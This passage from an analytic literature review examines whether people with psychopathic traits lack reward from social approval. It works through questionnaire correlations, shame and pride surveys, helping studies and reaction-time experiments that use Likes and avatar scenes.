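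In a sample of 505, a correlation of .05 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.04 to .14, which rules out a large deficit among people like those in the sample. The Affective facet, which matters most for Byrnes's theory, correlated with Admiration at .01, with an interval from −.08 to .10. If the true correlation were −.08, someone two standard deviations above average in callousness would rate admiration only about 0.2 points lower than the average person on the seven-point scale. Measurement error weakens correlations, but correcting for it lowers the bottom of the interval only to about −.10.

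In both samples, people who scored higher on the Interpersonal facet, which covers charm and manipulation, enjoyed admiration slightly more. The correlation in the online sample fell from .10 to .06 and was no longer significant once Foulkes and colleagues controlled for age. Age is unlikely to explain the correlation of .21 among the London men, since most were in their early twenties, but a sample of 110 gives only a rough estimate.

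After controlling for age, the correlation with the Antisocial facet in the online sample also became significant (−.10). This is the only sign of a deficit in either sample, and it comes from the least reliable facet score and from people whom Byrnes would probably place in his anger group.

People with more psychopathic traits reported enjoying parties and groups about as much as other people did (the association with total psychopathy was .08 in both samples). They also reported enjoying sex more (.20 online and .41 in London).

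These surveys could still have missed a small number of people with no approval reward. If 1% of people were like this, a sample of 505 would contain about five of them. Suppose they scored 2.5 standard deviations above everyone else on psychopathy and two standard deviations below everyone else on Admiration. They would change the overall correlation by .01 × .99 × 2.5 × −2, or about −.05, and a slight positive correlation among the other 500 would cancel that out. The adult results therefore count against the claim that approval reward weakens steadily as psychopathic traits increase, but they provide very little evidence about whether a few people lack it entirely.

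### Whether social reward is "inverted"

Foulkes and colleagues found that the enjoyment of kindness falls as psychopathic traits rise. They call their main result "inverted" social reward, meaning that cruelty is enjoyable and kindness is not, and add that people with high psychopathic traits find being kind unappealing rather than merely feeling indifferent to it. The correlations do not show this, because a person can enjoy kindness less than average and still enjoy it.

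The average ratings from the same 505 people can be used to estimate roughly how someone whose total psychopathy score is two standard deviations above average would answer. Negative Social Potency has a standard deviation of 1.09, so this person's predicted rating is 2.04 + (2 × .70 × 1.09), or about 3.6. The same calculation gives about 5.2 for both Prosocial Interactions and Admiration. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so this person still leans towards denying that he enjoys cruelty and still agrees that he enjoys kindness. The predicted ratings for cruelty and kindness become equal only at about 3.4 standard deviations above average, a score very few people reach.

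These are straight-line predictions and individuals vary around them, so some people may well have the inverted pattern. Researchers used a statistical method to group 1,892 Dutch and Flemish people, mostly female students, by the similarity of their SRQ answers, which produced four groups. The two largest, together 89% of the sample, enjoyed cruelty little. A group of 154 enjoyed almost everything, including kindness, flattery and, to a fairly high degree, cruelty. The smallest group, 50 people or under 3% of the sample, had a relatively high enjoyment of cruelty and a low enjoyment of kindness.

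The two groups that enjoyed cruelty had the most psychopathic traits, and both also enjoyed approval. The group of 154 enjoyed flattery a lot, and the group of 50 enjoyed it moderately. The group of 50 also had the highest social anxiety, which usually centres on being judged or rejected. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such people don't care what others think of them. However, the researchers grouped people by their answers about reward, not by how callous they were, so callous people who don't enjoy cruelty could be in the other two groups. The group that enjoyed almost everything may also include people who tend to agree with any statement.

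Careless answers could account for part of the inverted pattern in the online sample. Someone who clicks at random will average 4 on every subscale, which is far above the norm for cruelty and far below the norm for kindness. They will also average 3 out of 5 on the psychopathy questionnaire, which is probably well above the norm. A few such people would make psychopathic traits seem to go with cruelty and coldness. The researchers removed five people for obviously repetitive answers, but random clicking is harder to spot. It could also explain the odd result that online participants with higher scores for rule-breaking scored higher on Passivity (.13), the subscale that includes "I enjoy following someone else's rules".

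Among the London men, who answered with an experimenter present, that correlation disappeared (−.03) and the one between total psychopathy and kindness shrank to −.19. The correlation with cruelty was still .58, so carelessness cannot explain most of it. Carelessness also cannot explain the result for admiration. Random answers average 4, which is below the average of 5.1 for Admiration, so careless answering would have created an apparent deficit, but the online sample showed none.

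### A smaller sample with a different result

In a later study of 154 adults, about three quarters of them women and with an average age of 22, people who scored higher on the Affective facet did tend to report less enjoyment of admiration (r = −.18). In a follow-up with 42 of the same adults, those who scored higher on the Antisocial facet tended to respond less accurately in a computer game that offered admiration as a prize. The researchers concluded that psychopathic traits went with reduced reward from admiration, but this conclusion rests on only these two correlations.

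The questionnaire result concerns callousness, where evidence for Byrnes's theory is most needed, but it is statistically fragile. The confidence interval runs from roughly −.33 to −.02, and the p-value was .031 without any correction for multiple tests. The researchers calculated 30 correlations between psychopathy scores and SRQ subscales, and chance alone would make one or two look significant at the usual threshold. The result would narrowly have failed the correction that Foulkes and colleagues applied to their own results.

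The high proportion of women does not obviously explain the difference. When Foulkes and colleagues analysed men and women separately in their online sample, none of the significant differences between the sexes involved Admiration. The three adult samples used versions of the same psychopathy scale, so combining them is reasonable. Weighting each by its size gives an average correlation between callousness and enjoying admiration of about −.02, with an interval from −.09 to .05. This assumes that the true correlation is the same in all three samples, which may not be right, but it suggests that any deficit among adults is small.

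### Callous teenagers

The best questionnaire evidence for Byrnes's hypothesis comes from school pupils. *Social Reward Questionnaire—Adolescent Version and its association with callous–unemotional traits* (Foulkes, Neumann and colleagues, 2017) adapted the SRQ for 11- to 16-year-olds. The adaptation removed the questions about sex and simplified two items. For example, "achieving recognition from others" became "getting praise from others". At two London state schools, 568 pupils completed the new version during morning registration.

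The pupils also rated themselves on six statements that measure callous-unemotional traits, such as "You feel bad or guilty when you do something wrong", and disagreeing with that statement counts as callous. The more callous pupils enjoyed cruelty more (.39) and kindness less (−.37), as in adults. They also enjoyed admiration less (−.14), and this correlation remained significant after correction. Its interval runs from about −.22 to −.06, so the association is unlikely to be zero, but the two scores share only 2% of their variation.

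The callousness scale was very unreliable. Its Cronbach's alpha was .30, and researchers usually want at least .70. With an alpha that low, pupils who gave a callous answer to one item often didn't give one to another, and it is unclear what the six items measure together. This kind of noise normally weakens correlations, and the standard correction would strengthen the −.14 to about −.30. But it would also strengthen the correlation with cruelty to .82 and the one with kindness to −.87, which would make callousness nearly the same thing as not enjoying kindness. Those correlations are too strong to believe, so the −.30 isn't trustworthy either.

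Foulkes and colleagues suggest that teenagers may take the questions about praise to mean praise from teachers and parents, which rebellious teenagers may not want, while adults may think of attention they can exploit. The researchers call this explanation speculative, and it can't be checked because the instructions ask pupils to answer about everyone they know.

Their suggestion matters for Byrnes, who expects teenagers to care about the approval of slightly older teenagers but not of middle-aged people. A callous boy who enjoys his friends' admiration but finds his form teacher's praise embarrassing would have a normal approval reward but score low on the questionnaire. The questionnaire would need separate questions about friends and teachers to distinguish him from a boy who enjoyed neither.

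### Whether kindness and approval fall together

In Byrnes's theory, low arousal weakens both sympathy reward and approval reward. If the enjoyment of kindness is a rough guide to sympathy, it should decline together with the enjoyment of admiration.

The teenagers' answers fit this. Pupils who enjoyed kindness also tended to enjoy admiration (a correlation of .39), and callous pupils enjoyed both less. The partial correlation between callousness and enjoyment of admiration, which holds enjoyment of kindness constant, is about .01, effectively zero. Callous teenagers therefore enjoy admiration less only to the extent that they enjoy kindness less. A single weakened mechanism would produce this pattern, but so would disliking most of the people around them.

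The adults' answers fit the theory less well. Admiration and Prosocial Interactions correlated at .35 in the online sample, so adults who enjoyed kindness less also tended to enjoy admiration less. Adults with more psychopathic traits enjoyed kindness less but did not enjoy admiration less. Among adults with equal enjoyment of kindness, total psychopathy correlates with admiration at about .25, and the Affective facet alone at .19. A callous adult thus seems to enjoy admiration more than an adult who isn't callous but enjoys kindness just as little.

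This combination is the hardest for Byrnes's theory to explain, because low arousal should reduce a callous person's enjoyment of admiration, though not necessarily eliminate it. The main uncertainty is how well these subscales match the rewards in his theory. People may enjoy being kind because others are happy, because others are grateful to them, or because they think of themselves as decent, and Byrnes would attribute the last two mostly to approval reward. Callous people's lower enjoyment of kindness could therefore be partly due to missing approval reward. These studies also didn't measure arousal, so we can't tell how many of the callous adults were Byrnes's low-arousal type.

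### What "I enjoy" leaves open

Foulkes and her colleagues used the words "I enjoy" to measure pleasure rather than goals. They point out that a person may want to be fair to others without enjoying it. But a manipulator may truthfully say that he enjoys admiration when he is pleased by what it gets him, like the salesman whose customers' praise brings him commissions.

Foulkes and colleagues give two explanations for the link between manipulative traits and the enjoyment of admiration. One is that admirers are easier to manipulate, so their admiration is useful. The other is that admiration feeds narcissism. Byrnes can accept the first, but the second is a problem for him because it means some people with psychopathic traits enjoy admiration for itself.

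Even if callous people enjoyed admiration only because it is useful, the adult results would still be hard to reconcile with the theory. Suppose an ordinary person's enjoyment of admiration has a strength of 5, with 3 coming from the approval itself and 2 from what it brings. The enjoyment of a person with no approval reward would have a strength of only 2, unless he found admiration much more useful than other people do. For callous people to enjoy admiration as much as everyone else, the extra usefulness would have to make up almost exactly for the missing reward, in two samples from different countries.

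Manipulative people have more uses for admiration, and manipulativeness and callousness tend to go together, so it is plausible that manipulativeness partly hides a negative link between callousness and enjoying admiration. If we assume that the Affective and Interpersonal facets correlate at .6, holding manipulativeness constant moves the correlation between callousness and admiration from .01 to about −.06 in the online sample, and from .06 to about −.08 among the London men. Both correlations are then in the direction Byrnes predicts, but still very small.

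Narcissism may hide a deficit in a similar way. In the online sample, narcissism correlated at .42 with Admiration, while a four-item measure of psychopathy correlated at −.04. Assuming, again, that narcissism and psychopathy correlate at .3, the correlation between psychopathy and Admiration would be about −.19 after controlling for narcissism. Byrnes has a reason to separate the two traits, because he thinks narcissists have unusually strong arousal responses to attention. But narcissism questionnaires usually include wanting to be admired, so controlling for narcissism also partly controls for the desire for admiration, which makes the result hard to interpret.

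Modesty could also distort the answers, because people who care what others think may play down their love of flattery, just as they may play down their callousness. They might answer 5 when the truth is 6. Someone with no approval reward has less reason to be modest and might truthfully answer 5, which would make the two look the same. The average answer was 5.1, so most people probably don't find it very hard to admit that they like recognition, and the distortion is probably small.

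Foulkes and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with more psychopathic traits reported helping more in public but less anonymously. If these reports are accurate, such people care whether others see them being good. They may want a good reputation that they can use later, or they may enjoy the approval itself. A questionnaire could help separate these motives by asking how much people enjoy compliments that cannot benefit them later.

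### Cruelty and the wish for power

Byrnes's theory also predicts that people with psychopathic traits want power over others about as much as most people do. Despite its name, the Negative Social Potency subscale doesn't test this, because it is about cruelty and exploitation. A person who wants to run the company and have everyone obey him, but has no wish to embarrass anybody, would score low on it.

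Foulkes and colleagues also gave the 505 adults a questionnaire about their goals in dealing with other people. Those who enjoyed cruelty attached more importance to hostile goals (.31) and less to dominant (−.24), submissive (−.20) and friendly ones (−.41). They seem to have rated most of the goals as unimportant, so the result for dominant goals doesn't show that they dislike being in charge. It also gives no sign that a high score on Negative Social Potency reflects a strong wish for dominance.

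It is unclear why callous people enjoy cruelty. Foulkes and colleagues say that the pleasure might come from the victim's pain or from power and control. The difference matters for Byrnes because a drive to feel feared could explain pleasure in power, but explaining pleasure in pain would require his further suggestion that bored people find cruelty stimulating. An item such as "I enjoy embarrassing others" fits all three explanations, since embarrassing someone can hurt them, show power over them and relieve boredom.

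The correlation of .70 between psychopathy and enjoyment of cruelty is also less informative than it looks, partly because the two questionnaires contain similar questions. The psychopathy questionnaire measures callousness and manipulation, and Negative Social Potency measures whether people enjoy being callous and using others, so anyone who admits to manipulating people on one is likely to admit to enjoying it on the other. People who are ashamed of such things may deny them on both, which would raise the correlation further. Nor is enjoying cruelty specific to psychopathy. In the same online sample, Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for personal gain, correlated with Negative Social Potency at .62, about as strongly as the four-item psychopathy measure did (.59).

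The school results suggest that overlapping questions don't fully explain the link between callousness and enjoying cruelty. The callousness items there concerned guilt and other people's feelings, yet the correlation with enjoying cruelty was still .39, despite the unreliable scale. Callous people probably enjoy cruelty somewhat more than others, and a missing approval reward would not by itself explain this. To find out whether they also have an ordinary desire for power, researchers would need to ask about leading, winning and being obeyed, in questions that don't involve hurting anyone.

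## Surveys of status motives, shame and fear of disapproval

Byrnes's theory is also about how much people want status and how much disapproval hurts them. The Social Reward Questionnaire measures neither, but other surveys do. In those surveys, people with more psychopathic traits want closeness less and report less guilt, as the theory predicts. The evidence that they care less about being admired or accepted is much weaker.

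### Power, image and acceptance

For *Psychopathy and Pride* (2018), researchers at Emory University and the University of Melbourne surveyed 339 American adults on Mechanical Turk, with an average age of about 39. Participants completed the 154-item Psychopathic Personality Inventory-Revised, which gives three scores. Fearless Dominance measures the bold, charming side of Lilienfeld's model, and Self-centered Impulsivity measures poor self-control, irresponsibility and egotism. Coldheartedness measures callousness, low empathy and lack of guilt, so it is the closest of the three to the Affective facet.

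The same people completed the Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI), which has a leadership and authority scale that measures desire for power without asking about hurting anyone. Scores on this scale correlated at .72 with Fearless Dominance, .24 with Coldheartedness and .21 with Self-centered Impulsivity. The first correlation partly reflects overlap, since Fearless Dominance includes social influence. The correlation with Coldheartedness is more informative, because nothing in the definition of callousness implies a wish to lead. Byrnes expects callous people to want power about as much as others do, but the callous people in this sample seem to want it slightly more. However, a person could endorse one of the items, "I have a natural talent for influencing people", out of confidence rather than ambition.

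A 2014 study led by Foulkes, summarised by Tansony in *Links Between Psychopathic Traits and Social Motivations*, asked 101 men from the general public more directly about their goals. Men with more affective and interpersonal psychopathic traits cared more about money and their own image, and less about their community and close bonds. The participants also read short stories about characters who were dominant or submissive and warm or cold. Men with more of these traits liked the dominant, cold characters more than other men did and thought their traits more desirable. They saw themselves in both these characters and the submissive, cold ones, so they may have been recognising the coldness.

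The result for image could mean that these men want prestige, which Byrnes's theory does not predict. Foulkes and her colleagues suspect that they want to look good for the benefits it brings. The finding that psychopathic traits were unrelated to how much the men wanted their peers to accept them supports this. But under Byrnes's theory, the men with more psychopathic traits should have wanted acceptance less, because wanting acceptance is close to what he means by approval reward. With 101 men, a correlation has to reach about .20 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest negative correlation.

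A 2017 study by Glenn and colleagues found a similar pattern in people's values. In *A multi-method investigation of motive dispositions* (Spantidaki Kyriazi, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2024), psychopathy predicted more investment in relative power and wealth and less in other people's welfare. Power and wealth can each bring both prestige and obedience, so asking people whether they would rather be respected or obeyed would separate the two motives better than these scales do.

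### Company without closeness

Spantidaki Kyriazi and colleagues separated affiliation, the desire for relationships that need not be close, from intimacy, the desire for warm, mutual bonds with particular people. Surveys often combine the two. They gave 125 psychology students at a Dutch university two psychopathy questionnaires, the SRP-SF and one based on the triarchic model. Affiliation was unrelated to psychopathic traits on either questionnaire (correlations of −.03 and .05). Students with more of these traits tended to want intimacy less, but the correlation was significant only for the triarchic questionnaire (−.25, against −.17 for the SRP-SF).

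The students also made hypothetical choices about money. Each named ten people, from the closest to the most distant, and for each of them chose repeatedly between a larger sum for themselves alone and €75 each. Such choices usually fit a simple formula:

v = V / (1 + sN)

Here v is the value a student places on the other person's share, N is how distant that person is, s is how quickly the value falls with distance, and V is v at a distance of zero. Students with higher triarchic scores had a lower V (−.20), but s was unrelated to psychopathic traits. They were therefore somewhat less generous even to the people closest to them, and their generosity fell with distance at the usual rate. The effect is small, as a student whose triarchic score was two standard deviations above average would have a predicted V about 9% below the average.

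An earlier study by Sherman and Lynam also found less sharing with close others. For *Psychopathy as a Disorder of Communion*, a thesis supervised by Lynam, Sherman gave 195 undergraduates several measures of closeness. The more psychopathic students felt less close to others and valued relationships less. Sherman suggests this may be central to psychopathy.

These findings fit Byrnes's theory but do little to distinguish approval from sympathy. A person may neglect close friends because he doesn't enjoy their happiness or because he doesn't enjoy their good opinion of him. The normal level of affiliation is consistent with Byrnes's theory, because he thinks a separate innate drive makes people want to think about and interact with others.

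Spantidaki Kyriazi and colleagues also recorded the activity of the students' smiling and frowning muscles while they looked at pictures of friendly scenes and of quarrels or competition. Students with more psychopathic traits smiled at the friendly scenes about as much as the others did. But students with few psychopathic traits smiled less at conflict than at friendliness, while those with many smiled equally at both. Scores on the Affective facet were among those that contributed to this difference. The researchers found it in an exploratory analysis after their planned tests showed nothing, so it needs replication. Looking at strangers being friendly to each other is also not the same as receiving approval.

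### Guilt, shame and being found out

Psychologists usually define shame as judging oneself to be bad and guilt as judging a particular action to be bad. *The Shame and Guilt Scales of the Test of Self-Conscious Affect-Adolescent (TOSCA-A)* adds that shame tends to make people hide, while guilt makes them apologise or repair the damage.

Guilt and shame need separate treatment here because they could come from different rewards. Suppose a man breaks his friend's camera. Sympathy would make him feel bad that she is upset, while approval reward would make him mind that she now thinks he is careless, and he could have either reaction without the other. Low guilt could therefore come from a lack of sympathy alone, so low shame is better evidence of a weak approval reward. *A Comparison of the Social-Adaptive Perspective and Functionalist Perspective* provides some support for separating the two,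 reporting that scores on a widely used shame scale were unrelated to empathy.

In *Psychopathy and Pride*, participants read short descriptions of wrongdoing and rated how likely they were to react in a given way. The sample guilt items describe situations where nobody finds out, such as a shop assistant giving you too much change and not noticing. In the sample shame items, other people do find out, as when a teacher tells the whole class that you tore an article out of a library journal.

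| Reaction | Fearless Dominance | Self-centered Impulsivity | Coldheartedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt: feeling bad about the act | −.24 | −.53 | −.56 |
| Guilt: trying to make up for it | −.16 | −.56 | −.50 |
| Shame: feeling like a bad person | −.42 | −.35 | −.50 |
| Shame: hiding or withdrawing | −.27 | .35 | not significant |

Coldhearted people thus expected to feel less bad about themselves even when a whole class knew what they had done. This is some of the best survey evidence for Byrnes's hypothesis in adults. The correlation of −.50 is far larger than any between callousness and the enjoyment of admiration.

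The correlation between Coldheartedness and shame is less specific to disapproval than it looks. People who said they would feel bad about a secret wrong also tended to say they would feel like a bad person if exposed (.72). Holding guilt about the secret wrong constant reduces the correlation between Coldheartedness and shame from −.50 to about −.17. Most of the shame deficit therefore overlaps with the guilt deficit, and lack of guilt is part of how the questionnaire defines Coldheartedness. Byrnes could reply that guilt over a secret wrong is partly imagined disapproval. That may be right, but the wrong in question, keeping extra change, also costs the shop money, so sympathy could explain the guilt too.

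The withdrawal result is also hard to interpret. Someone who doesn't care what his colleagues think has less reason to leave after they catch him stealing office supplies, yet coldhearted people were about as likely as others to say they would withdraw. They might leave for practical reasons, such as avoiding punishment.

Another survey casts more doubt on the shame deficit. Among 739 people from outside prisons and clinics, those with more primary psychopathic traits (callousness, selfishness and manipulation) were less prone to guilt but no less prone to shame. In a sample that large, a correlation of only .08 would have been significant. Reduced sympathy with intact sensitivity to disapproval is the pattern that would count against Byrnes. The two surveys used different questionnaires, and if the shame scale in the larger one combined feeling bad with wanting to hide, that would weaken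 any correlation with callousness, but it probably wouldn't remove one as strong as −.50.

Psychopathy Is' *Getting over it* raises the possibility that psychopathic traits sometimes begin as a way of coping with shame and guilt. Among 577 teenagers aged 15 to 19, those who felt more shame had more psychopathic traits, as did those who dealt with shame by avoiding it or attacking other people. Those who blamed themselves or withdrew had fewer. These results are compatible with the coping theory, but all the measures came from a single survey, so they cannot show that shame came first. Both this theory and Byrnes's predict that a callous adult will report little shame on a questionnaire. Under the coping theory, he may have learned to turn it into anger, whereas Byrnes thinks it was always faint.

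Fear of negative evaluation, the dread of being judged badly, would be a cleaner test. People can dread giving a speech or feel embarrassed after tripping in the street without having harmed anybody, so a lack of sympathy couldn't explain the absence of these feelings. The nearest result in *Psychopathy and Pride* is a correlation of −.61 between Coldheartedness and emotionality, a broad trait that includes worry. But emotionality also includes sentimentality and fear of physical danger, so the correlation is weak evidence that colder people fear judgement less. The Dutch and Flemish group that enjoyed cruelty but not kindness had high social anxiety, which suggests the opposite.

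### Pride

Byrnes's theory predicts that callous people feel less authentic pride. *Psychopathy and Pride* measured authentic pride by asking people how well words such as "accomplished" described them, and hubristic pride by asking the same about words such as "arrogant".

Coldheartedness was unrelated to authentic pride (r = .02). In a sample of 339, this makes a negative correlation stronger than about −.13 unlikely. People higher in Fearless Dominance reported much more authentic pride (.62), and those higher in Self-centered Impulsivity reported less (−.32). The people who lacked authentic pride were therefore the impulsive ones, whom Byrnes would probably place in his anger group, not the callous ones.

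Byrnes could object that the scale doesn't measure pride in his sense. Authentic pride correlated at .80 with self-esteem and .77 with extraversion, so a high score may mostly reflect confidence. A person could call himself accomplished because he has met his own goals, without imagining anyone's admiration. But Byrnes thinks people see themselves largely as they imagine others see them. If that's true, a person with little approval reward should find it less rewarding to think of himself as accomplished, and coldhearted people's scores show no sign of this.

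The study was designed to test an idea from the psychologist David Lykken, who thought that pride could replace guilt as a reason to behave well. A fearless child who isn't deterred by punishment might still behave well to keep seeing himself as a good and competent person. This resembles Byrnes's account of good behaviour when nobody is watching, except that Lykken expected pride to motivate some psychopathic people.

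The results gave little support to Lykken. Authentic pride did not weaken the link between Fearless Dominance and antisocial behaviour. The link between Coldheartedness and antisocial behaviour was stronger among people with more authentic pride, though the difference explained under 3% of the variation in such behaviour. This is compatible with Byrnes's theory that people take up whatever their friends and idols admire, which may be toughness or successful fraud. But that explanation assumes that these coldhearted people care what at least some others think.

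### Helping in public and helping unseen

Foulkes and colleagues cite White's (2013) *Who cares when nobody is watching?* for earlier research on helping. White asked 539 American undergraduates, three quarters of them women, how well statements about helping described them. One was about helping best "when people are watching me", and another was about helping people who don't know who helped them. Other statements measured altruism, meaning helping without expecting anything in return.

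White used the Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale, which researchers can divide into egocentric, callous and antisocial parts. White's analysis seems to swap two of the labels, treating the ten-item scale as callousness and the four-item scale as egocentricity. White's introduction, *Risky Sexual Behavior and Psychopathy* and *Relations of Distinct Psychopathic Personality Traits with Anxiety and Fear* all give egocentricity ten items and callousness four. The table uses these labels, which are probably correct.

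| Psychopathy score | Public helping | Anonymous helping | Altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary psychopathy | .45 | −.19 | −.56 |
| Egocentricity (ten items) | .46 | −.16 | −.55 |
| Callousness (four items) | .24 | −.10 | −.33 |
| Antisociality (five items) | .10 | −.10 | −.28 |

The average student rated the public statements at 2.1 out of 5 and the anonymous ones at 3.0. For a student two standard deviations above average in primary psychopathy, the predicted ratings are about 2.9 and 2.7. An audience seems to matter more to such students than to others. If approval reward weakened as psychopathic traits increased, an audience should matter less to these students, unless they had some other use for it.

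The students may well have had an aim such as winning favours from classmates, and the statements don't distinguish an audience that can repay them from one that can't. Once White controlled for the other parts of the scale, only the ten-item egocentricity score still predicted more public helping. The callousness score predicted neither public nor anonymous helping on its own. With the labels corrected, the preference for an audience appears mainly among selfish and manipulative students, which fits an instrumental explanation. Callous students showed no particular indifference to being watched, although a four-item scale with an alpha of .62 could miss a small effect.

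Some students may also have answered dishonestly, since those who care about approval have more reason to deny that they help for show. Public helping correlated at −.66 with altruism, which suggests that the statements about public helping partly measure willingness to admit selfish motives. Some of the correlation of .45 may therefore reflect indifference to looking bad, which would favour Byrnes.

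Anonymous helping is a test of imagined approval because the helper can't get approval from anyone else. Students with more primary psychopathic traits reported less of it, as the theory predicts, but the two scores share under 4% of their variation. In White's analysis, lower empathy accounted for slightly less than a third of this link. Weaker imagined approval could account for some of the rest, but so could selfishness. Experiments, unlike these survey items, can control who is watching and what the audience can do.

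### Narcissism and the charming psychopath

If narcissistic personality disorder comes from an unusually strong response to attention, as Byrnes thinks, narcissism should be rare among people with little approval reward. But in *Psychopathy and Pride*, all three psychopathy scores rose with the NPI's scale for grandiose exhibitionism, which includes the item "I know that I am good because everybody keeps telling me so". The correlation was .55 for Fearless Dominance and .28 for both Self-centered Impulsivity and Coldheartedness. Holding the other two scores constant reduces the figure for Coldheartedness to about .1, so callousness itself is not clearly linked to a greater taste for showing off, nor is it linked to a weaker one.

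Byrnes has a good reason not to rely on the NPI. He points out that patients with narcissistic personality disorder score about the same on it as other people, so it may not measure the disorder he is trying to explain. Its items are mostly boastful, which suits grandiose narcissism. Many psychologists distinguish this from vulnerable narcissism, in which people are insecure and easily hurt by criticism. *Narcissism & Self-Conscious Emotion Traits* predicted that vulnerable narcissists would be more prone to shame and that grandiose ones would not. Vulnerable narcissism fits Byrnes's description of the disorder better, and grandiose narcissism resembles the Interpersonal facet of psychopathy.

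Byrnes could therefore say that his hypothesis applies to the Affective facet but not the Interpersonal one. Callous people would have low arousal and little interest in approval, while charming, grandiose people would respond strongly to attention. But callousness and charm tend to occur in the same people. If one arousal response produced callousness when weak and charm when strong, people with more of one trait should usually have less of the other.

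His imaginary Phoebe, who responds to eye contact but hardly at all to glimpsing someone, suggests a way around this. A more extreme Phoebe could be callous and still love attention. She would also be psychopathic and have a working approval reward, so the hypothesis would describe only callous people who don't share her love of attention.

How much Byrnes would lose by narrowing the hypothesis depends on how psychopathy is defined. In Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy's *Ask the Psychopathy Expert*, Lynam argues that antagonism, or meanness, should be a necessary and nearly sufficient part of the definition. He says that the DSM-5's alternative model adds traits such as attention seeking to ASPD to make it psychopathic, but that these traits do not increase the risk of antisocial behaviour. On his view, a cold person with no charm can be a central case of psychopathy. For researchers who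 treat boldness and charm as essential, the narrower hypothesis would leave out many of the people they most want to explain.

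## Experiments with approval, exclusion and an audience

Most of the evidence so far comes from what people say about themselves. Experiments can measure how quickly people work for approval, how they react when others exclude them, and whether they give more when somebody is watching. These experiments have not clearly shown that people with psychopathic traits are indifferent to approval. But most of the studies were small, and the approval participants could get was usually either imaginary or useful to them.

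### Working for Likes

The London men who answered Foulkes and colleagues' questionnaires also played two computer games, one for money and one for social approval. In each round, a symbol showed the player whether a quick response had a 0%, 50% or 100% chance of winning a point. A green square then appeared, and he had to press the space bar within half a second. If he won, the screen showed "+1" with a pound sign in one game and with Facebook's thumbs-up "Like" symbol in the other. Earlier experiments had compared a currency sign with a smiling face, which differ in much more than the kind of reward.

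Eight men were excluded for missing or mistiming too many rounds, which left 102. These men pressed faster as the chance of a point rose, and about equally fast in the two games, so the Like seems to have motivated them about as much as the pound did.

None of the four psychopathy facets predicted how fast the men pressed for either prize. If callous men found approval less rewarding, they should have pressed more slowly for Likes, producing a positive correlation between Affective scores and reaction time. The correlations were .01 when the chance of a Like was 50% and .05 when it was 100%. With 102 men, a correlation of .05 is compatible with a true value of up to about .24. The results therefore show no sign of a deficit in callous men, but they don't rule out a modest one.

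The only significant results came from subtracting each man's reaction time for Likes from his reaction time for money. Compared with their speed for money, men who scored higher on the Interpersonal facet were relatively fast for Likes, whereas the researchers had expected men with more psychopathic traits to be relatively slow.

| Chance of a point | Interpersonal facet and reaction time for money | Interpersonal facet and reaction time for Likes | Interpersonal facet and the difference |
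|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −.02 | −.11 | .13 |
| 50% | .02 | −.20 | .30 (significant) |
| 100% | .09 | −.14 | .27 (significant) |

A difference between two measures can correlate with a trait even when neither measure does. An example with four imaginary men shows how this happens.

| Man | Interpersonal score | Money (ms) | Likes (ms) | Difference (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 250 | 240 | +10 |
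| B | High | 350 | 340 | +10 |
| C | Low | 250 | 260 | −10 |
| D | Low | 350 | 360 | −10 |

Here the Interpersonal score correlates at 0 with reaction time for money, at −.20 with reaction time for Likes and at 1 with the difference between the two. The correlation for Likes is weak because high scorers are only 20 milliseconds faster than low scorers, while A and C are generally 100 milliseconds faster than B and D. Subtracting one time from the other removes each man's general speed and leaves only his preference.

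If reaction times are equally spread out in the two games, the general formula is:

r(difference) = (r(money) − r(Likes)) / √(2(1 − c))

Here c is the correlation between the men's reaction times in the two games. At the 50% chance, the numerator is .02 + .20 = .22, and the result is .30 if c is about .73. A correlation of that size is believable for two nearly identical games, so the finding is arithmetically sound.

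The result is still hard to interpret, as Foulkes and colleagues acknowledge, because a man can be relatively fast for Likes by being slow for money. Nearly all of the .22 at the 50% chance comes from the Likes, as does about three fifths of the difference at the 100% chance, so manipulative men may have been slightly keener on Likes. However, part of the pattern was there when no point was available. The clearest case is the Lifestyle facet, which correlated with the difference at .18 when there was no chance of a point and at .17 when a point was certain. Neither correlation was significant, but wanting a reward can't explain a preference that is just as strong when no reward is available.

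Every man received £10 regardless of his score and was told to earn as many points as possible. This removed the practical benefit of approval, but it also meant that nobody was approving of the men. A Facebook Like comes from someone who has looked at your photo, whereas these thumbs-up symbols came from a program that had timed a key press. Byrnes's proposed circuit responds when people think about a person, so a thumbs-up symbol might not engage it at all.

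Foulkes and colleagues again point out that admirers are useful to manipulative people. Nobody could use these Likes, though, so for this to explain the result, the Like symbol would have to have become attractive because Likes had been useful in the past.

### Applause for an avatar

The study of 154 adults in which callous people reported slightly less enjoyment of admiration also included games of this kind, with more vivid rewards. Each player chose a cartoon avatar, then tried to hit a target faster than their own practice average. After a monetary win, the player saw a coin go into the avatar's jar and heard a cash register. After a social win, the player saw the avatar with other people in one of four kinds of scene: receiving applause, socialising in a large group, letting others take the lead, or bullying someone. In neutral rounds, the avatar just stood there.

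The 135 players with usable results hit the target in about 71% of both the money rounds and the social rounds, compared with 61% of the neutral rounds. No psychopathy facet predicted performance. But there were only 12 social rounds, and their prizes mixed applause with bullying, so someone who enjoyed cruelty and cared nothing for applause could have done as well as anyone else.

In a second game, 42 of the same people played 12 rounds for each kind of scene, with the scene's name printed on the cue. Players were much faster for applause (247 milliseconds on average) than for bullying (360). Of the 32 tests involving psychopathic traits (four prizes, two measures and four facets), two were significant, and chance alone should produce one or two. People with higher Antisocial scores hit the target less often for applause (−.31), and people with higher Lifestyle scores were faster for socialising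 (−.34). The Affective facet did not predict performance for applause, but a sample of 42 is only large enough to reliably detect a correlation of about .42 or more.

The game is also a doubtful measure of how much people want admiration. Players who said they enjoyed admiration were not significantly faster for applause, but they were faster in the neutral rounds (−.33), which suggests general eagerness. *The Influence of Dimensional Psychopathology on Social Reward Processing* (Aldridge-Waddon, 2021) tried the same approach with 15 patients of a forensic psychiatric service. Such patients are more likely to have marked psychopathic traits, but with 15 people a correlation has to exceed .5 to be significant.

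### Being left out of a game

In Cyberball, the standard laboratory test of exclusion, the participant tosses a ball on a screen with two other players, who are supposedly people in other rooms but are actually controlled by a program. After a few throws, the other players start throwing only to each other.

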